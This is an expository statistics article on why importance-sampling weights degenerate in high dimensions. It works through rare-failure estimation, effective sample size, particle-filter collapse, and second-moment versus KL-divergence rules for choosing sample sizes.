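# Weight degeneracy of importance sampling in high-dimensional input spaces

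## What is importance sampling, and what does it mean for its weights to degenerate?

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution using random draws from another. Engineers use it mainly for rare failures, such as a bridge that sags past its safety limit or a power grid that blacks out. The analyst draws inputs from a distribution under which the failure happens often, then gives each draw a weight that corrects for the change of distribution. Sometimes one or two weights are far larger than the rest, and the estimate depends almost entirely on those draws, however many the computer made. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy, or collapse.

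Weight degeneracy depends on the mismatch between the target and proposal distributions, added up over all directions of the input space. High-dimensional inputs, where a single draw is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, are known for causing it. That reputation is only partly deserved, because the total mismatch can be very small with a thousand inputs and ruinous with ten.

The nominal distribution f describes the inputs the system receives in use. The failure region A is the set of inputs on which the system fails, and the failure probability p is the probability that a draw from f lands in A. In importance sampling, the analyst draws from a proposal distribution g instead of f. Some papers call g the auxiliary, biasing or importance density. The letters f and g also denote the densities of the two distributions.

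### What plain Monte Carlo costs

Plain Monte Carlo draws n inputs from f, runs the system on each and reports the fraction that failed. Each run fails independently with probability p, so the fraction has variance p(1 − p)/n, and for small p its standard deviation relative to p is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires n = 100/p runs, or about 29 million for p = 3.4 in a million, the value used in all the worked examples below. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, applies the same rule to a failure probability of one in a billion and gets 10¹¹ runs.

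With far fewer runs, plain Monte Carlo usually estimates the failure probability as zero. At p = 3.4 in a million, a study of 1,000 runs would see no failures 99.7% of the time. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, though, so plain Monte Carlo needs as many runs for two inputs as for two million.

### The estimator

Importance sampling draws X₁, …, Xₙ from g and computes

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(Xᵢ) · f(Xᵢ)/g(Xᵢ),

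where I(x) is 1 if x lies in A and 0 otherwise. The ratio f(x)/g(x) is the importance weight. An input that g produces ten times as often as f does counts for a tenth. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole study equals p:

E(p̂) = ∫ I(x) · (f(x)/g(x)) · g(x) dx

= ∫ I(x) · f(x) dx = p.

The proof is that the two g's cancel, which requires only that g be positive wherever f is positive inside A. The choice of g therefore doesn't change the long-run average, but it greatly affects the scatter around it.

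*Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a tutorial for the PyApprox software library, illustrates the mechanism in one dimension. It defines failure as a standard normal variable exceeding 2, which happens 2.3% of the time. Of 120 draws from the standard normal distribution, f, one failed. Of 120 draws from a narrower normal distribution centred at 2.5, most failed. Among these failures, the ones just past the threshold carried the largest weights, because f is most likely to produce them.

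One proposal removes the scatter. It is f conditioned on failure, which has density f(x)/p inside A and zero outside. Every draw from it fails and has weight exactly p, so a single draw gives the right answer. Owen calls it "perfect, but unattainable". Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues (2017) estimate failure probabilities for power-generation systems in *On the Optimal Importance Process for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process*. They explain that writing down this density requires p, the number they want to estimate. They instead choose a g as close to it as they can, simulating a more fragile system and weighting the results.

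### Standard Gaussian space and the design point

Most of the theory assumes that f is a standard Gaussian, meaning that the d inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This is less restrictive than it looks, because many other inputs can be transformed into standard normal variables. If an input Y has a continuous cumulative distribution function F, then F(Y) is uniform between 0 and 1, and applying the inverse of the normal distribution function to F(Y) gives a standard normal variable. For dependent inputs, the analyst transforms one input at a time, using the distribution of each given the ones before it. The transformation changes the shape of the failure region but leaves p unchanged. The analyst must know the input distribution well enough to write the transformation down.

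In standard Gaussian space, the density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so the failure input nearest the origin is the most likely one. Engineers call it the design point, or the most probable failure point, and find it by minimising the distance from the origin among inputs that fail.

The simplest failure region is everything beyond a flat boundary at some distance from the origin. For any d, its probability is the chance that one standard normal variable exceeds that distance. A distance of 4.5 gives a probability of 3.4 in a million. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, remark that virtually every applied paper tests new schemes on this case.

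### Two kinds of weight

Divide the estimator by p, and it becomes a plain average of a slightly different ratio:

p̂/p = (1/n) · Σ v(Xᵢ), where v(x) = I(x) · f(x) / (p · g(x)).

This v, the failure-restricted weight, is the density of f conditioned on failure, divided by g. The ordinary weight is w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and its values outside A do not enter the sum. The mean of v under g is 1, so the relative error of p̂ is exactly the scatter of an average of v's. Beh and colleagues study v for that reason.

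The ordinary weight matters for another task, general reweighting, which uses one set of draws from g to estimate the averages of many functions under f. Bayesian statisticians do this routinely. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove a separate theorem for each task. Their theorem for general reweighting depends on w and covers all functions with a given mean square; the worst case is the constant function 1. For rare events, they replace f with f conditioned on A. A small absolute error is not enough for this task, because an estimate within 0.001 of the truth is useless when the truth is 3.4 in a million.

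Many papers report only the behaviour of w, even when the goal is to estimate a failure probability. How misleading this can be depends on the spread of each weight, which two numbers measure.

The second moment of a weight is the mean of its square under g. Both weights have mean 1, so the variance of each is its second moment minus 1. The second moment is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the weight is constant. If v has second moment M, then p̂ has relative variance (M − 1)/n.

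The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from f to g is the average of log w over draws from f. The failure-restricted version averages log v over failures drawn from f. Each is zero when the two distributions it compares are the same. The logarithm makes the KL divergence less sensitive to a few very large weights, and the exponential of the divergence never exceeds the corresponding second moment.

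Now take the flat boundary at distance 4.5 and compare two proposals. One is f itself, which is plain Monte Carlo. The other is f moved bodily so that its centre sits on the design point. Both second moments and both divergences follow from normal integrals:

| | Plain Monte Carlo (g = f) | Gaussian centred on the design point |
|---|---|---|
| Second moment of the ordinary weight | 1 | 620 million |
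| Second moment of the failure-restricted weight | 294,000 | 6.1 |
| KL divergence from f to g | 0 | 10.1 |
| KL divergence from f conditioned on failure to g | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| Draws for a 10% relative error in p | 29 million | about 510 |

Plain Monte Carlo has perfect ordinary weights, since every w equals 1, but it needs 29 million runs. The shifted proposal needs only about 510, even though its ordinary weights look hopeless. Its enormous values of w belong to inputs near the origin or on the side away from the design point, which f produces all the time and the shifted g almost never does. None of those inputs fails, so their weights do not harm p̂. No figure in the table depends on d, because the two densities differ only in the direction of the design point and their matching factors in all other directions cancel.

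The same confusion appears in proofs. Beh and colleagues point out that analysts often bound the second moment of v by ignoring the failure indicator, which gives a bound of the second moment of w divided by p². They call this bound "extremely rough" for small p. In the example, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹, while the second moment of v is actually 6.1.

### Effective sample size and collapse

Outside textbook cases nobody knows the second moment, and the analyst has only the n weights from the run. The standard summary of these weights is the effective sample size (ESS), the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. Equivalently, if the weights are normalised to add up to one, the ESS is 1 over the sum of their squares. Equal weights give an ESS of n. If one draw out of 1,000 holds 90% of the total weight and the other 999 share the rest evenly, the squared normalised weights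 sum to 0.81 plus about 0.00001, and the ESS is about 1.2.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the effective sample size (ESS) formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong. The formula was meant to estimate how many direct draws from f would be as accurate as the n weighted ones, and its derivation gives roughly n divided by the second moment of w. The derivation drops the function whose average the analyst wants. For a failure probability, that function is the failure indicator, so the usual ESS describes the wrong weight. The paper also points out that the ESS can never exceed n, even though a good proposal can be more accurate than direct sampling, which is why analysts use one for rare failures. The ESS can also never fall below 1, so it cannot reveal that an estimator has infinite variance.

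The first defect is easy to fix by setting the weight of every non-failing draw to zero before computing the ESS. The unknown p is a common factor of all the v's, so it cancels. When the resulting ESS is much smaller than n, the relative error of p̂ is roughly 1/√ESS.

An example from Owen shows how badly weights can degenerate, and also that an estimate can be accurate when the ESS is a small fraction of the draws. He estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days. His first proposal made all ten tasks four times as long on average. Out of 10,000 draws, the ESS was about 4.9 and one draw had 43% of the weight, even though the problem has only ten inputs. He then stretched only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, this gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000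 with a standard error of about 1%. The ESS was 7,470, under 4% of the draws, yet the variance was about 1,200 times lower than that of plain Monte Carlo. Stretching the other six tasks had moved the proposal much further from the original distribution while producing few additional runs over 70 days.

*Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) describes weight degeneracy as the largest normalised weight approaching one while all the others approach zero. Formally, the weights collapse if the largest normalised weight tends to one in probability over a sequence of problems with growing dimension d, where n may grow too. The ESS then also tends to 1, because it lies between 1/m and 1/m² when the largest normalised weight is m. For a failure probability, the definition applies to v, normalised over the draws that failed.

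Judging p̂ requires checking the weights of the failing draws as well as counting them. Beh and colleagues prove that the expected number of failing draws can grow without limit while p̂ does not converge to p. Even if the weights are not degenerate, p̂ can be wrong because no draw reached the failures that contribute most to p.

Chatterjee and Diaconis construct an extreme case of the second problem. Let g be uniform on a million points, and let f put just over half its probability on the last point and spread the rest evenly over the others. A sample of 1,000 draws misses the last point 99.9% of the time. When it does, every weight is exactly one half and the ESS is 1,000, the maximum, but the estimate of the total probability is one half instead of 1. Similarly, if the proposal hardly ever visits a failure region, p̂ is too low even though the weights look fine.

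## Why do the weights spread out as the dimension grows?

Suppose the coordinates of the input are independent under both the nominal distribution f and the proposal g. Each density is then a product of d one-dimensional densities. The importance weight is therefore a product as well, and its logarithm is a sum:

log w(x) = log w₁(x₁) + log w₂(x₂) + … + log w_d(x_d).

The terms of log w are independent, so their variances add. If every coordinate has the same mismatch, the variance of log w grows in proportion to d and its standard deviation in proportion to √d. By the central limit theorem, log w is roughly normal for large d, so w is roughly log-normal.

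If f is a standard Gaussian and the proposal has the right centre but is 10% too wide in every coordinate, each coordinate adds 0.022 to the variance of log w. With ten inputs, the standard deviation of log w is 0.47, and a draw whose log w is one standard deviation above average has 2.6 times the weight of a draw one standard deviation below. With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 4.7 and that ratio is 12,000. The mean weight is 1 in both cases, but with 1,000 inputs the median is only about 1/15,000, so the mean depends on a few very large weights.

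### How one draw comes to dominate

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, studied how the dimension d affects the largest weight in particle filters. These filters track a changing system, such as the atmosphere, with a set of weighted draws and update the weights when new observations arrive. For large d, they write the log weight of a draw as a constant plus σ√d times a standard normal variable, where σ measures the mismatch per coordinate. The ratio of the largest weight to the second largest is then exp(σ√d · g), where g is the gap between the two largest normal values.

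That gap hardly depends on the problem. Among 1,000 standard normal values, the largest exceeds the second largest by about 0.3 on average. In the example above, with σ√d = 4.7, the largest weight is typically three or four times the second largest. With 10,000 inputs, σ√d is about 15 and the factor is more than fifty. Adding draws narrows the gap very slowly.

In their simulations, Bengtsson and colleagues drew from a standard Gaussian and weighted each draw by how well it matched a noisy observation of all d coordinates. They increased the sample size as d to the power 2.5, from 316 draws at d = 10 to 100,000 at d = 100, and repeated each setting 400 times. The largest normalised weight still moved towards one. The weights also collapsed when the observation noise had much heavier tails, with independent Cauchy noise in each coordinate, in runs of up to 400 dimensions and 3.2 million draws.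 They then proved theorems on how fast the sample must grow to avoid collapse.

The same thing happens in applied work. *Bayesian computational methods*, a survey by Robert (2010), fits a regression model for yes-or-no outcomes, and the largest weight becomes increasingly dominant as the number of coefficients rises from one to ten. Robert concludes that the proposal has to fit increasingly well as the dimension rises. *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* (2025) plots 1,000 normalised weights from one step of a simulation. One exceeds 0.4, a few others are large and the rest are near zero. The largest weight alone keeps the ESS below 6.25.

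The log-normal approximation is good for typical weights but poor for the largest ones, which determine the second moment. A log-normal weight with mean 1 and the same log variance as the 10%-too-wide proposal at d = 1,000 would have a second moment of nearly 4 billion, but the true value is 4.4 million. Gaussians don't require the approximation because their integrals can be computed exactly.

### A proposal of the wrong width

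Let f be standard Gaussian and let g have the same centre but standard deviation s in every coordinate. The second moment of the weight is the integral of f²/g. In one coordinate,

f(x)²/g(x) = (s/√(2π)) · exp(−x² · (1 − 1/(2s²))),

which is an unnormalised Gaussian curve with area s²/√(2s² − 1). Independence turns the d-dimensional integral into a product of d such areas:

second moment = (s²/√(2s² − 1))^d.

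For s = 1.1 the factor per coordinate is 1.0154, so the product is only 1.17 at d = 10 but 4.4 million at d = 1,000.

Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024) give a more readable derivation of the same result in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*. They use the fact that the weight depends on the draw only through its squared distance from the origin, which follows a (scaled) chi-squared distribution. If the variance of f is 1 + ε times that of g, each coordinate multiplies the second moment of the weight by 1/√(1 − ε²). For small ε, the second moment is therefore close to exp(dε²/2), which is the same for ε and −ε. Equal percentage errors in the proposal's standard deviation have less symmetrical effects. A proposal that is 10% too narrow has ε = 0.23, while one that is 10% too wide has ε = −0.17. At d = 1,000, the second moment for the narrow proposal is 1.9 trillion.

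In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all draws from the standard Gaussian f lie in a thin shell between about 30.1 and 33.1 from the origin, and half lie within 31.6. Draws from the wider g lie in a shell of radius 34.8. Only about one in 50,000 of them comes within 31.6 of the origin, and those few must represent half of the nominal distribution.

Geffner and Domke (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*, tried a cruder mismatch. The variances of their target rose evenly across the coordinates to a maximum of 10, starting near 0.2 in the larger problems, while their proposal had variance 9 in every coordinate. From d = 100 upwards, the two largest weights held almost all the mass with 10, 100 or 1,000 draws. By the formula, the second moment for this pair is about 6 at d = 10 and about 12 billion at d = 100, so going from 10 draws to 1,000 could not make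 a difference.

### A proposal in the wrong place

Now let g have the right width and a centre shifted by a vector m. The weight is exp(−m·x + |m|²/2). Under g its logarithm is exactly normal, with mean −|m|²/2 and variance |m|², so the weights are exactly log-normal, and

second moment = exp(|m|²).

The second moment of the weights depends only on the length of the shift, not on the number of dimensions or how the shift is divided among the coordinates. Moving one coordinate by 4.5 gives a second moment of 620 million, whether there are ten inputs or a million. Moving each of 1,000 coordinates by about 0.14 gives the same second moment, because the total shift has the same length.

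When a coordinate has both errors, its factor is (s²/√(2s² − 1)) · exp(m²/(2s² − 1)). Extra width therefore somewhat reduces the effect of a shift, but it also increases s²/√(2s² − 1).

| Proposal, compared with a standard Gaussian f | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% too wide in every coordinate | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| 10% too wide in every coordinate | 1.17 | 4.6 | 4.4 million |
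| 10% too narrow in every coordinate | 1.33 | 17 | 1.9 trillion |
| 30% too narrow in any one coordinate | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Shifted by 0.1 in every coordinate | 1.11 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| Shifted by 4.5 in one coordinate | 620 million | 620 million | 620 million |

*Second moment of the ordinary weight. A value of 1 means no loss.*

### The variance of one half

The infinite entries come from the exponent in f²/g. When the proposal's variance s² is one half, the term 1 − 1/(2s²) is zero, so f²/g is constant and the area under it is infinite. When s² is less than one half, f²/g grows without limit in both tails, and the area is again infinite. One such direction makes the whole product infinite, however well the proposal fits in the others.

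The directions need not be the coordinate axes. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so the analyst can use the axes along which a Gaussian proposal has independent components. The variances along those axes are the eigenvalues of the proposal's covariance matrix. Beh, Shadmi and Simatos (2023), in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes*, state the condition that every eigenvalue must exceed one half. They note that under an earlier analysis based on the variance of the estimates, importance sampling is inapplicable when this condition fails. They instead use the mean absolute error, which can still go to zero when the variance is infinite.

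It is easy to violate the condition by accident. In the running example, the system fails when its first coordinate exceeds 4.5. Among the failures that f produces, this coordinate has mean 4.70 and variance 0.039, because the failures cluster near the boundary. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as those failures is a natural proposal, and Beh and colleagues point out that it has the smallest KL divergence from f conditioned on failure of any Gaussian. But its variance in the failure direction is far below one half, so even the failure-restricted weight has an infinite second moment. About one failure in 3,400 lies beyond 6, where this proposal puts roughly two draws in 100 billion, so the estimate would normally be slightly below the true value. The error bar computed from the sample would be finite, but meaningless because the estimator's true variance is infinite.

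A standard precaution is to use a proposal with heavier tails. Owen suggests replacing a fitted Gaussian with a t distribution "for safety". This removes the infinite variance, but in high dimension it can bring back the earlier problem. A proposal with an independent t distribution in each coordinate differs from f in every coordinate, and each difference contributes a factor above one.

### When more inputs do no harm

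Exponential growth in d depends on each new coordinate adding as much mismatch between f and g as the last. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) make this point in *Importance Sampling* to dispute the general claim that the method suffers from a curse of dimensionality. They confirm that with d identical independent coordinates, the second moment is the one-coordinate value raised to the power d. But they argue that the trouble arises because f and g become perfectly distinguishable as d goes to infinity, not because of the product form. In the width example, the average of the squared coordinates tends to 1 under f and to 1.21 under g, so with enough coordinates one can tell from a single draw which distribution it came from. In the limit, no finite weight can turn one distribution into the other.

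In many applications, the later coordinates matter less and less. If the inputs describe a random field, such as the stiffness of a material from point to point, the first few might describe its broad variation and the rest might add finer and finer detail. Suppose the proposal is shifted by 1 in the first coordinate, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The squared shifts sum to less than π²/6, so the second moment is below 5.2 for any number of inputs. It is 4.7 at d = 10 and 5.18 at d = 1,000.

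For Gaussians with independent coordinates and every variance above one half, the second moment stays bounded as inputs are added if the squared shifts and the squared relative errors in the variances both have finite sums. If either sum is infinite, the second moment grows without limit.

### The running example in 1,000 dimensions

The discussion so far concerns the ordinary weight. In the failure-restricted weight v, the failure indicator removes the large weights of inputs that do not fail, but it does not protect the estimate from errors in directions unrelated to failure.

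Failure depends only on the first coordinate, so the second moment of v splits into a factor for that coordinate and an ordinary factor for each of the others. Write b = 4.5 and let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With the proposal centred on the design point and of unit width, f²/g in the first coordinate is exp(b²) times a normal density centred at −b. Its integral over the failure region is exp(b²) · Q(2b), and dividing by p² gives

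exp(20.25) · Q(9)/p² = (6.23 × 10⁸) · (1.13 × 10⁻¹⁹)/(1.15 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 6.1.

If g matches f in the other d − 1 coordinates, each of those coordinates contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight, so the 510 runs computed earlier are enough in any dimension.

Now suppose the proposal is 10% too wide in every coordinate except the first, which is unchanged. These other coordinates don't affect failure, so they have the same distribution among failing inputs as among all inputs, and the failure indicator removes none of their large weights. Each one multiplies the second moment by the full factor of 1.0154. Together, the 999 coordinates multiply it by 4.3 million, to about 26 million.

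| Proposal in the directions irrelevant to failure | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as f | 510 | 510 | 510 |
| 1% too wide | 510 | 520 | 640 |
| Shifted by 0.1 in each | 570 | 1,500 | 13 million |
| 10% too wide | 600 | 2,700 | 2.6 billion |
| 10% too narrow | 690 | 9,900 | 1.2 quadrillion |
| Plain Monte Carlo, for comparison | 29 million | 29 million | 29 million |

*Runs needed for a 10% relative error (root mean square) in p = 3.4 in a million. Every proposal except plain Monte Carlo is centred on the design point, with unit width, in the first coordinate.*

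The slightly wide proposal becomes worse than plain Monte Carlo at 706 irrelevant directions. At d = 1,000 it needs about ninety times as many runs, even though roughly half of its draws produce a failure, compared with one in 294,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

These are root-mean-square figures, and for the wide proposal they overstate the error of a typical study. Half of its second moment comes from draws whose irrelevant coordinates lie within about 29.2 of the origin, and fewer than one draw in ten trillion falls that close. A study of realistic size contains no such draws, so its estimate is usually too low, but by less than the variance would suggest. The KL divergence from f conditioned on failure reverses the ranking of the two methods. It is 10.1 for the wide proposal and 12.6 for plain Monte Carlo, compared with 1.5 for the proposal with the right width. By either measure, though,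 a 10% error in width along the irrelevant directions removes most or all of the gain from shifting to the design point.

The same arithmetic explains the results for Owen's software project, which has no Gaussian variables. He gave the ten tasks exponentially distributed durations. Making a task k times as long on average multiplies the second moment of the ordinary weight by k²/(2k − 1), which is 16/7, or about 2.3, for k = 4. Doing this to all ten tasks gives a second moment of about 3,900, so 10,000 draws should have an ESS of around 2.6. He got 4.9, and the observed ESS tends to be too high in such cases because the sample lacks the largest weights. Stretching only the four critical tasks gives a second moment of 27, so 200,000 draws should have an ESS of about 7,300. He got 7,470. Stretching the other six tasks had multiplied the second moment by about 143.

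A well-placed proposal must therefore match f conditioned on failure in every direction, as well as produce failures. In the directions irrelevant to failure, this means matching f itself, and the tolerance for error in each of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With 1,000 irrelevant inputs, a width error of about 1.9% in each doubles the second moment, as does a shift of 0.026 in each. With a million, a width error of 0.06% is enough to double it. When the analyst knows f, the simplest way to stay within the tolerance is to keep f unchanged in those directions. The shifted Gaussian with unit covariance does this automatically.

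## How many samples does it take to prevent collapse?

The number of draws needed grows roughly exponentially with the mismatch between the proposal and target distributions. Statisticians measure this mismatch by the variance of the log weight, the second moment of the weight, or the KL divergence. These measures can give sample sizes that differ by a factor of a thousand or more for the same problem.

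### Collapse in particle filters

In a particle filter, each draw, or particle, is one possible state of the system. When an observation arrives, the filter weights each particle by how probable that observation would be if the particle were the true state. The proposal is the forecast before the observation, and the target, which takes the place of f, is the forecast corrected for the observation.

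The number of variables, d, can exceed a million in weather models. For systems whose coordinates and observation errors are independent and identically distributed, Bengtsson and colleagues prove that the largest normalised weight tends to 1 if the logarithm of the sample size n grows more slowly than the cube root of d. To avoid collapse, n must grow at least exponentially in the cube root of d.

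The proof compares the largest weight with the sum of all the others. The log weight has standard deviation τ = σ√d. If the log weights are normal, the largest of n is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the next few are separated by gaps of about 1/√(2 log n) standard deviations. The ratio of two weights is the exponential of τ times the gap between their logs, measured in standard deviations, so the sum of the other weights is on average about √(2 log n)/τ times the largest. This sum is close to zero relative to the largest weight unless log n is comparable with τ², and therefore with d.

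The cube root of d appears because the normal approximation is poor for the largest weights. In the general case, Bengtsson and colleagues can rely on the approximation only out to about d^(1/6) standard deviations, so √(2 log n) has to stay below d^(1/6). They report that finer arguments replace the cube root with the square root. When the forecast and observation errors are both Gaussian, d itself replaces the root.

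Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, prove nearly this result for the Gaussian case, showing that the weights collapse whenever (log n)(log d)/d tends to zero. Raising every weight to a fixed power below one, a simple form of tempering, does not change the conclusion. Resampling, in which the filter copies heavy particles and drops light ones, does not change it either. It makes the weights equal again, but the copies all come from the same few particles.

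Bickel and colleagues also show that collapse depends on an effective dimension rather than on d. They scale the observations so that their errors have variance 1, then take the covariance matrix of the error-free observations under the forecast. Each eigenvalue of this matrix measures how uncertain the forecast is in one direction compared with the observation, and the effective dimension is the sum of the eigenvalues. If this sum stays finite as the number of coordinates grows, the second moment of the weights stays bounded and the weights do not collapse. A direction in which the forecast is much more precise than the observation has an eigenvalue near zero, and the weights barely depend on it.

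Agapiou and colleagues derive the same sum for linear problems with Gaussian noise and possibly infinitely many unknowns. They prove that the sum is finite exactly when the target has a density relative to the proposal, and that the second moment is then finite for almost all data. They also consider the number of large eigenvalues separately from their size. If k eigenvalues have a large value C and the rest are negligible, the second moment is at least roughly C^(k/2). Ten eigenvalues of 100 give a lower bound of about 10 billion. A single eigenvalue of 100 gives only about 10, and raising it to 10,000 gives about 100. One extremely precise observation therefore requires far fewer samples than many moderately precise ones.

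### How many particles?

Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues (2008), in *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering*, put a number on the simplest case, in which the coordinates are independent with unit variance and the filter observes each one separately. In their simulations, the required number of particles grew exponentially with the dimension. A 200-dimensional state needs at least 10¹¹. Their theory shows that the exponent depends on τ², the variance of the log likelihood, rather than on the dimension as such. (In this filter the log likelihood is the log weight, up to a constant.)

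For linear Gaussian systems, τ² has a formula. Slivinski and Snyder, in *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters*, give its average over observations as

τ² = Σ λ(1 + 3λ/2),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λ just described. If the observation errors also have unit variance, every λ is 1, so τ² is 2.5 per coordinate and 500 for 200 coordinates. Forecasters can estimate the eigenvalues from a cheaper filter that they already run, and so find out whether a particle filter is feasible before building one. Slivinski and Snyder tried this on Lorenz-96, a standard nonlinear test model, and found that the theory remained useful there.

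A better proposal lowers the exponent but does not remove it. Snyder's *Particle filters, the "optimal" proposal and high-dimensional systems* studies a proposal that uses the new observation when it moves each particle forward. It is called optimal because, for a given earlier state, the weight does not depend on where the particle lands. With the ordinary proposal, 1,000 particles and 160 coordinates, the largest weight was close to 1 in more than 400 of 1,000 simulations. The optimal proposal did better at every dimension tried. When the forecast and the observation are equally uncertain, it cuts τ² from 2.5 to 0.5 per coordinate, a factor of 5. In simulations, the logarithm of the required number of particles grew 4.6 times more slowly with the dimension, but the growth was still linear.

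These results can't be used to choose the number of particles, because the normal approximation holds only while √(2 log n) is much smaller than τ, when the filter is still close to collapse. Setting the two equal gives n = exp(τ²/2), which is more than 10¹⁰⁸ for τ² = 500. This figure is much too high because a normal log weight has no upper limit, whereas no particle can have a larger weight than one that matches the observation exactly.

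### The second-moment rule

Two more general rules require neither Gaussian distributions nor independent coordinates. Agapiou and colleagues base theirs on ρ, the second moment of the ordinary weight. If the analyst normalises the weights to add up to one and uses them to average a function with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4ρ/n. This bound holds for every such function and every n, provided only that ρ is finite.

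The error of the normalised estimate is at most the error of the unnormalised one plus the error of the average weight, which should be 1. Each error has variance at most ρ/n. Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the mean squared error of the normalised estimate is at most 4ρ/n.

This bound is of little use for a rare failure. With the proposal centred on the design point at distance 4.5, it guarantees an error of 10% of p only after about 2 × 10²² draws, although about 510 are enough. A bound for rare failures should use the second moment of v instead.

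A sample size of the order of the second moment, ρ, can be necessary as well as sufficient, depending on which averages the analyst wants. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from the mismatch between target and proposal. The intuition is that n weights can only be so uneven. Even if one draw holds all the weight, the second moment of the n weights, scaled to have mean 1, is just n, and their KL divergence from equal weights is log n, so the sample cannot reproduce a larger mismatch. Agapiou and colleagues quote one consequence, that n must be of the order of ρ if the estimate is to be accurate for every function with a bounded mean square under g. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) works through many examples of the second-moment rule and shows how the dimension and the observation noise affect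 it.

### The KL rule

Chatterjee and Diaconis ask how many draws make the error small with high probability, which can be far fewer than the variance suggests. Their answer is about exp(D), where D is the KL divergence from f to g. More exactly, suppose that n = exp(D + t) for some positive t, and that the function has mean square 1 under f. Then the mean absolute error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > D + t/2),

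where the probability refers to draws from f. D is the mean of log w over such draws, so the bound is small once t is several times larger than the fluctuations of log w around that mean. With only exp(D − t) draws, the estimate of the constant function 1, whose true average is 1, probably comes out well below 1.

Both halves of the proof use a cutoff. To show that n = exp(D + t) draws are enough, Chatterjee and Diaconis discard every draw whose weight exceeds a = exp(D + t/2). The remaining weights then have a second moment of at most a, so the sampling error is at most √(a/n) = e^(−t/4). The discarded draws represent the part of f where log w exceeds its mean by more than t/2, which is small if t is large enough.

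The proof of the other direction uses a lower cutoff, a = exp(D − t/2). The weights average 1 under g, so each draw has probability at most 1/a of having a weight above a. A sample much smaller than a therefore usually contains no such draws. But most of f's probability mass lies where the weights exceed a, so the estimate misses most of it.

For a shifted Gaussian, D is half the squared length of the shift and the second moment is exp(2D). A shift of 4.5 gives an exp(D) of about 25,000 and a second moment of about 620 million. In the 200-dimensional particle filter with unit error variance, D averages ½ log 2 per coordinate, so exp(D) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Snyder and colleagues' figure of 10¹¹ particles is the minimum for a successful filter. Estimating all averages accurately, including the hardest ones, takes many more.

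The KL rule also implies that the required sample size can grow slowly with the dimension d. If the eigenvalues in the particle filter are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective dimension grows without limit and the filter eventually collapses at any fixed sample size. But D averages only ½ log(d + 1), so the required sample size grows roughly like √d, from about 32 at d = 1,000 to about 1,000 at d = 1 million.

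Chatterjee and Diaconis give an even milder example, without Gaussian variables. The target is the uniform distribution over paths that move only up or right from one corner of an m-by-m grid to the opposite corner. Under the proposal, a fair coin toss chooses each step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which only one direction is possible. Here exp(D) is about √(πm)/4, and log w varies little. On a grid with a million squares per side, each path has two million steps, but exp(D) is only about 440.

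### The two rules on one example

If f is a standard Gaussian with 1,000 inputs and the proposal is 10% too wide in every coordinate, the width formula gives a second moment of 4.4 million. Estimating the total probability with a root-mean-square error of 10% therefore takes about 440 million draws. By contrast, the KL divergence is 8.5, and exp(8.5) is only about 5,000.

The gap comes from the variation in log w. Over draws from f, D is the average of log w, while the second moment is the average of w. The standard deviation of log w under f is about 3.9, so an input one standard deviation above the mean has almost 50 times the typical weight. A few inputs with very large weights dominate the average of w but hardly affect the average of log w. Half of the second moment comes from the roughly one in 4,000 nominal inputs whose weights are about two billion or more. Most averages would barely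 change if the sample missed those inputs.

Even so, 5,000 draws are far too few. The weight is largest near the origin, where the wide proposal rarely places draws. In any sample, part of f's probability lies closer to the origin than any of the draws. No draw represents that part, so the estimated total probability is usually too low by roughly that amount.

| Draws | Share of f closer to the origin than a typical sample reaches | Root-mean-square relative error, from the second moment |
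|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 73% | 3,000% |
| 100,000 | 44% | 660% |
| 1 million | 25% | 210% |
| 10 million | 13% | 66% |
| 100 million | 6% | 21% |
| 1 billion | 2% | 7% |

*Estimating the total probability of f, which is 1, with 1,000 inputs and a proposal 10% too wide in each. A typical sample reaches the distance within which one draw should fall on average.*

For small samples, the root-mean-square error again overstates the typical error. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes tens of millions of draws. The second-moment rule overestimates this number by a factor of ten or twenty, while exp(D) underestimates it by a factor of several thousand.

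The bound of Chatterjee and Diaconis does not give a practical figure either. For this proposal, it guarantees a mean error of 10% only after about 8 trillion draws, far more than the second-moment rule requires. They warn that their bounds may not be tight, since they aimed for upper and lower limits that match on a logarithmic scale rather than the best constants.

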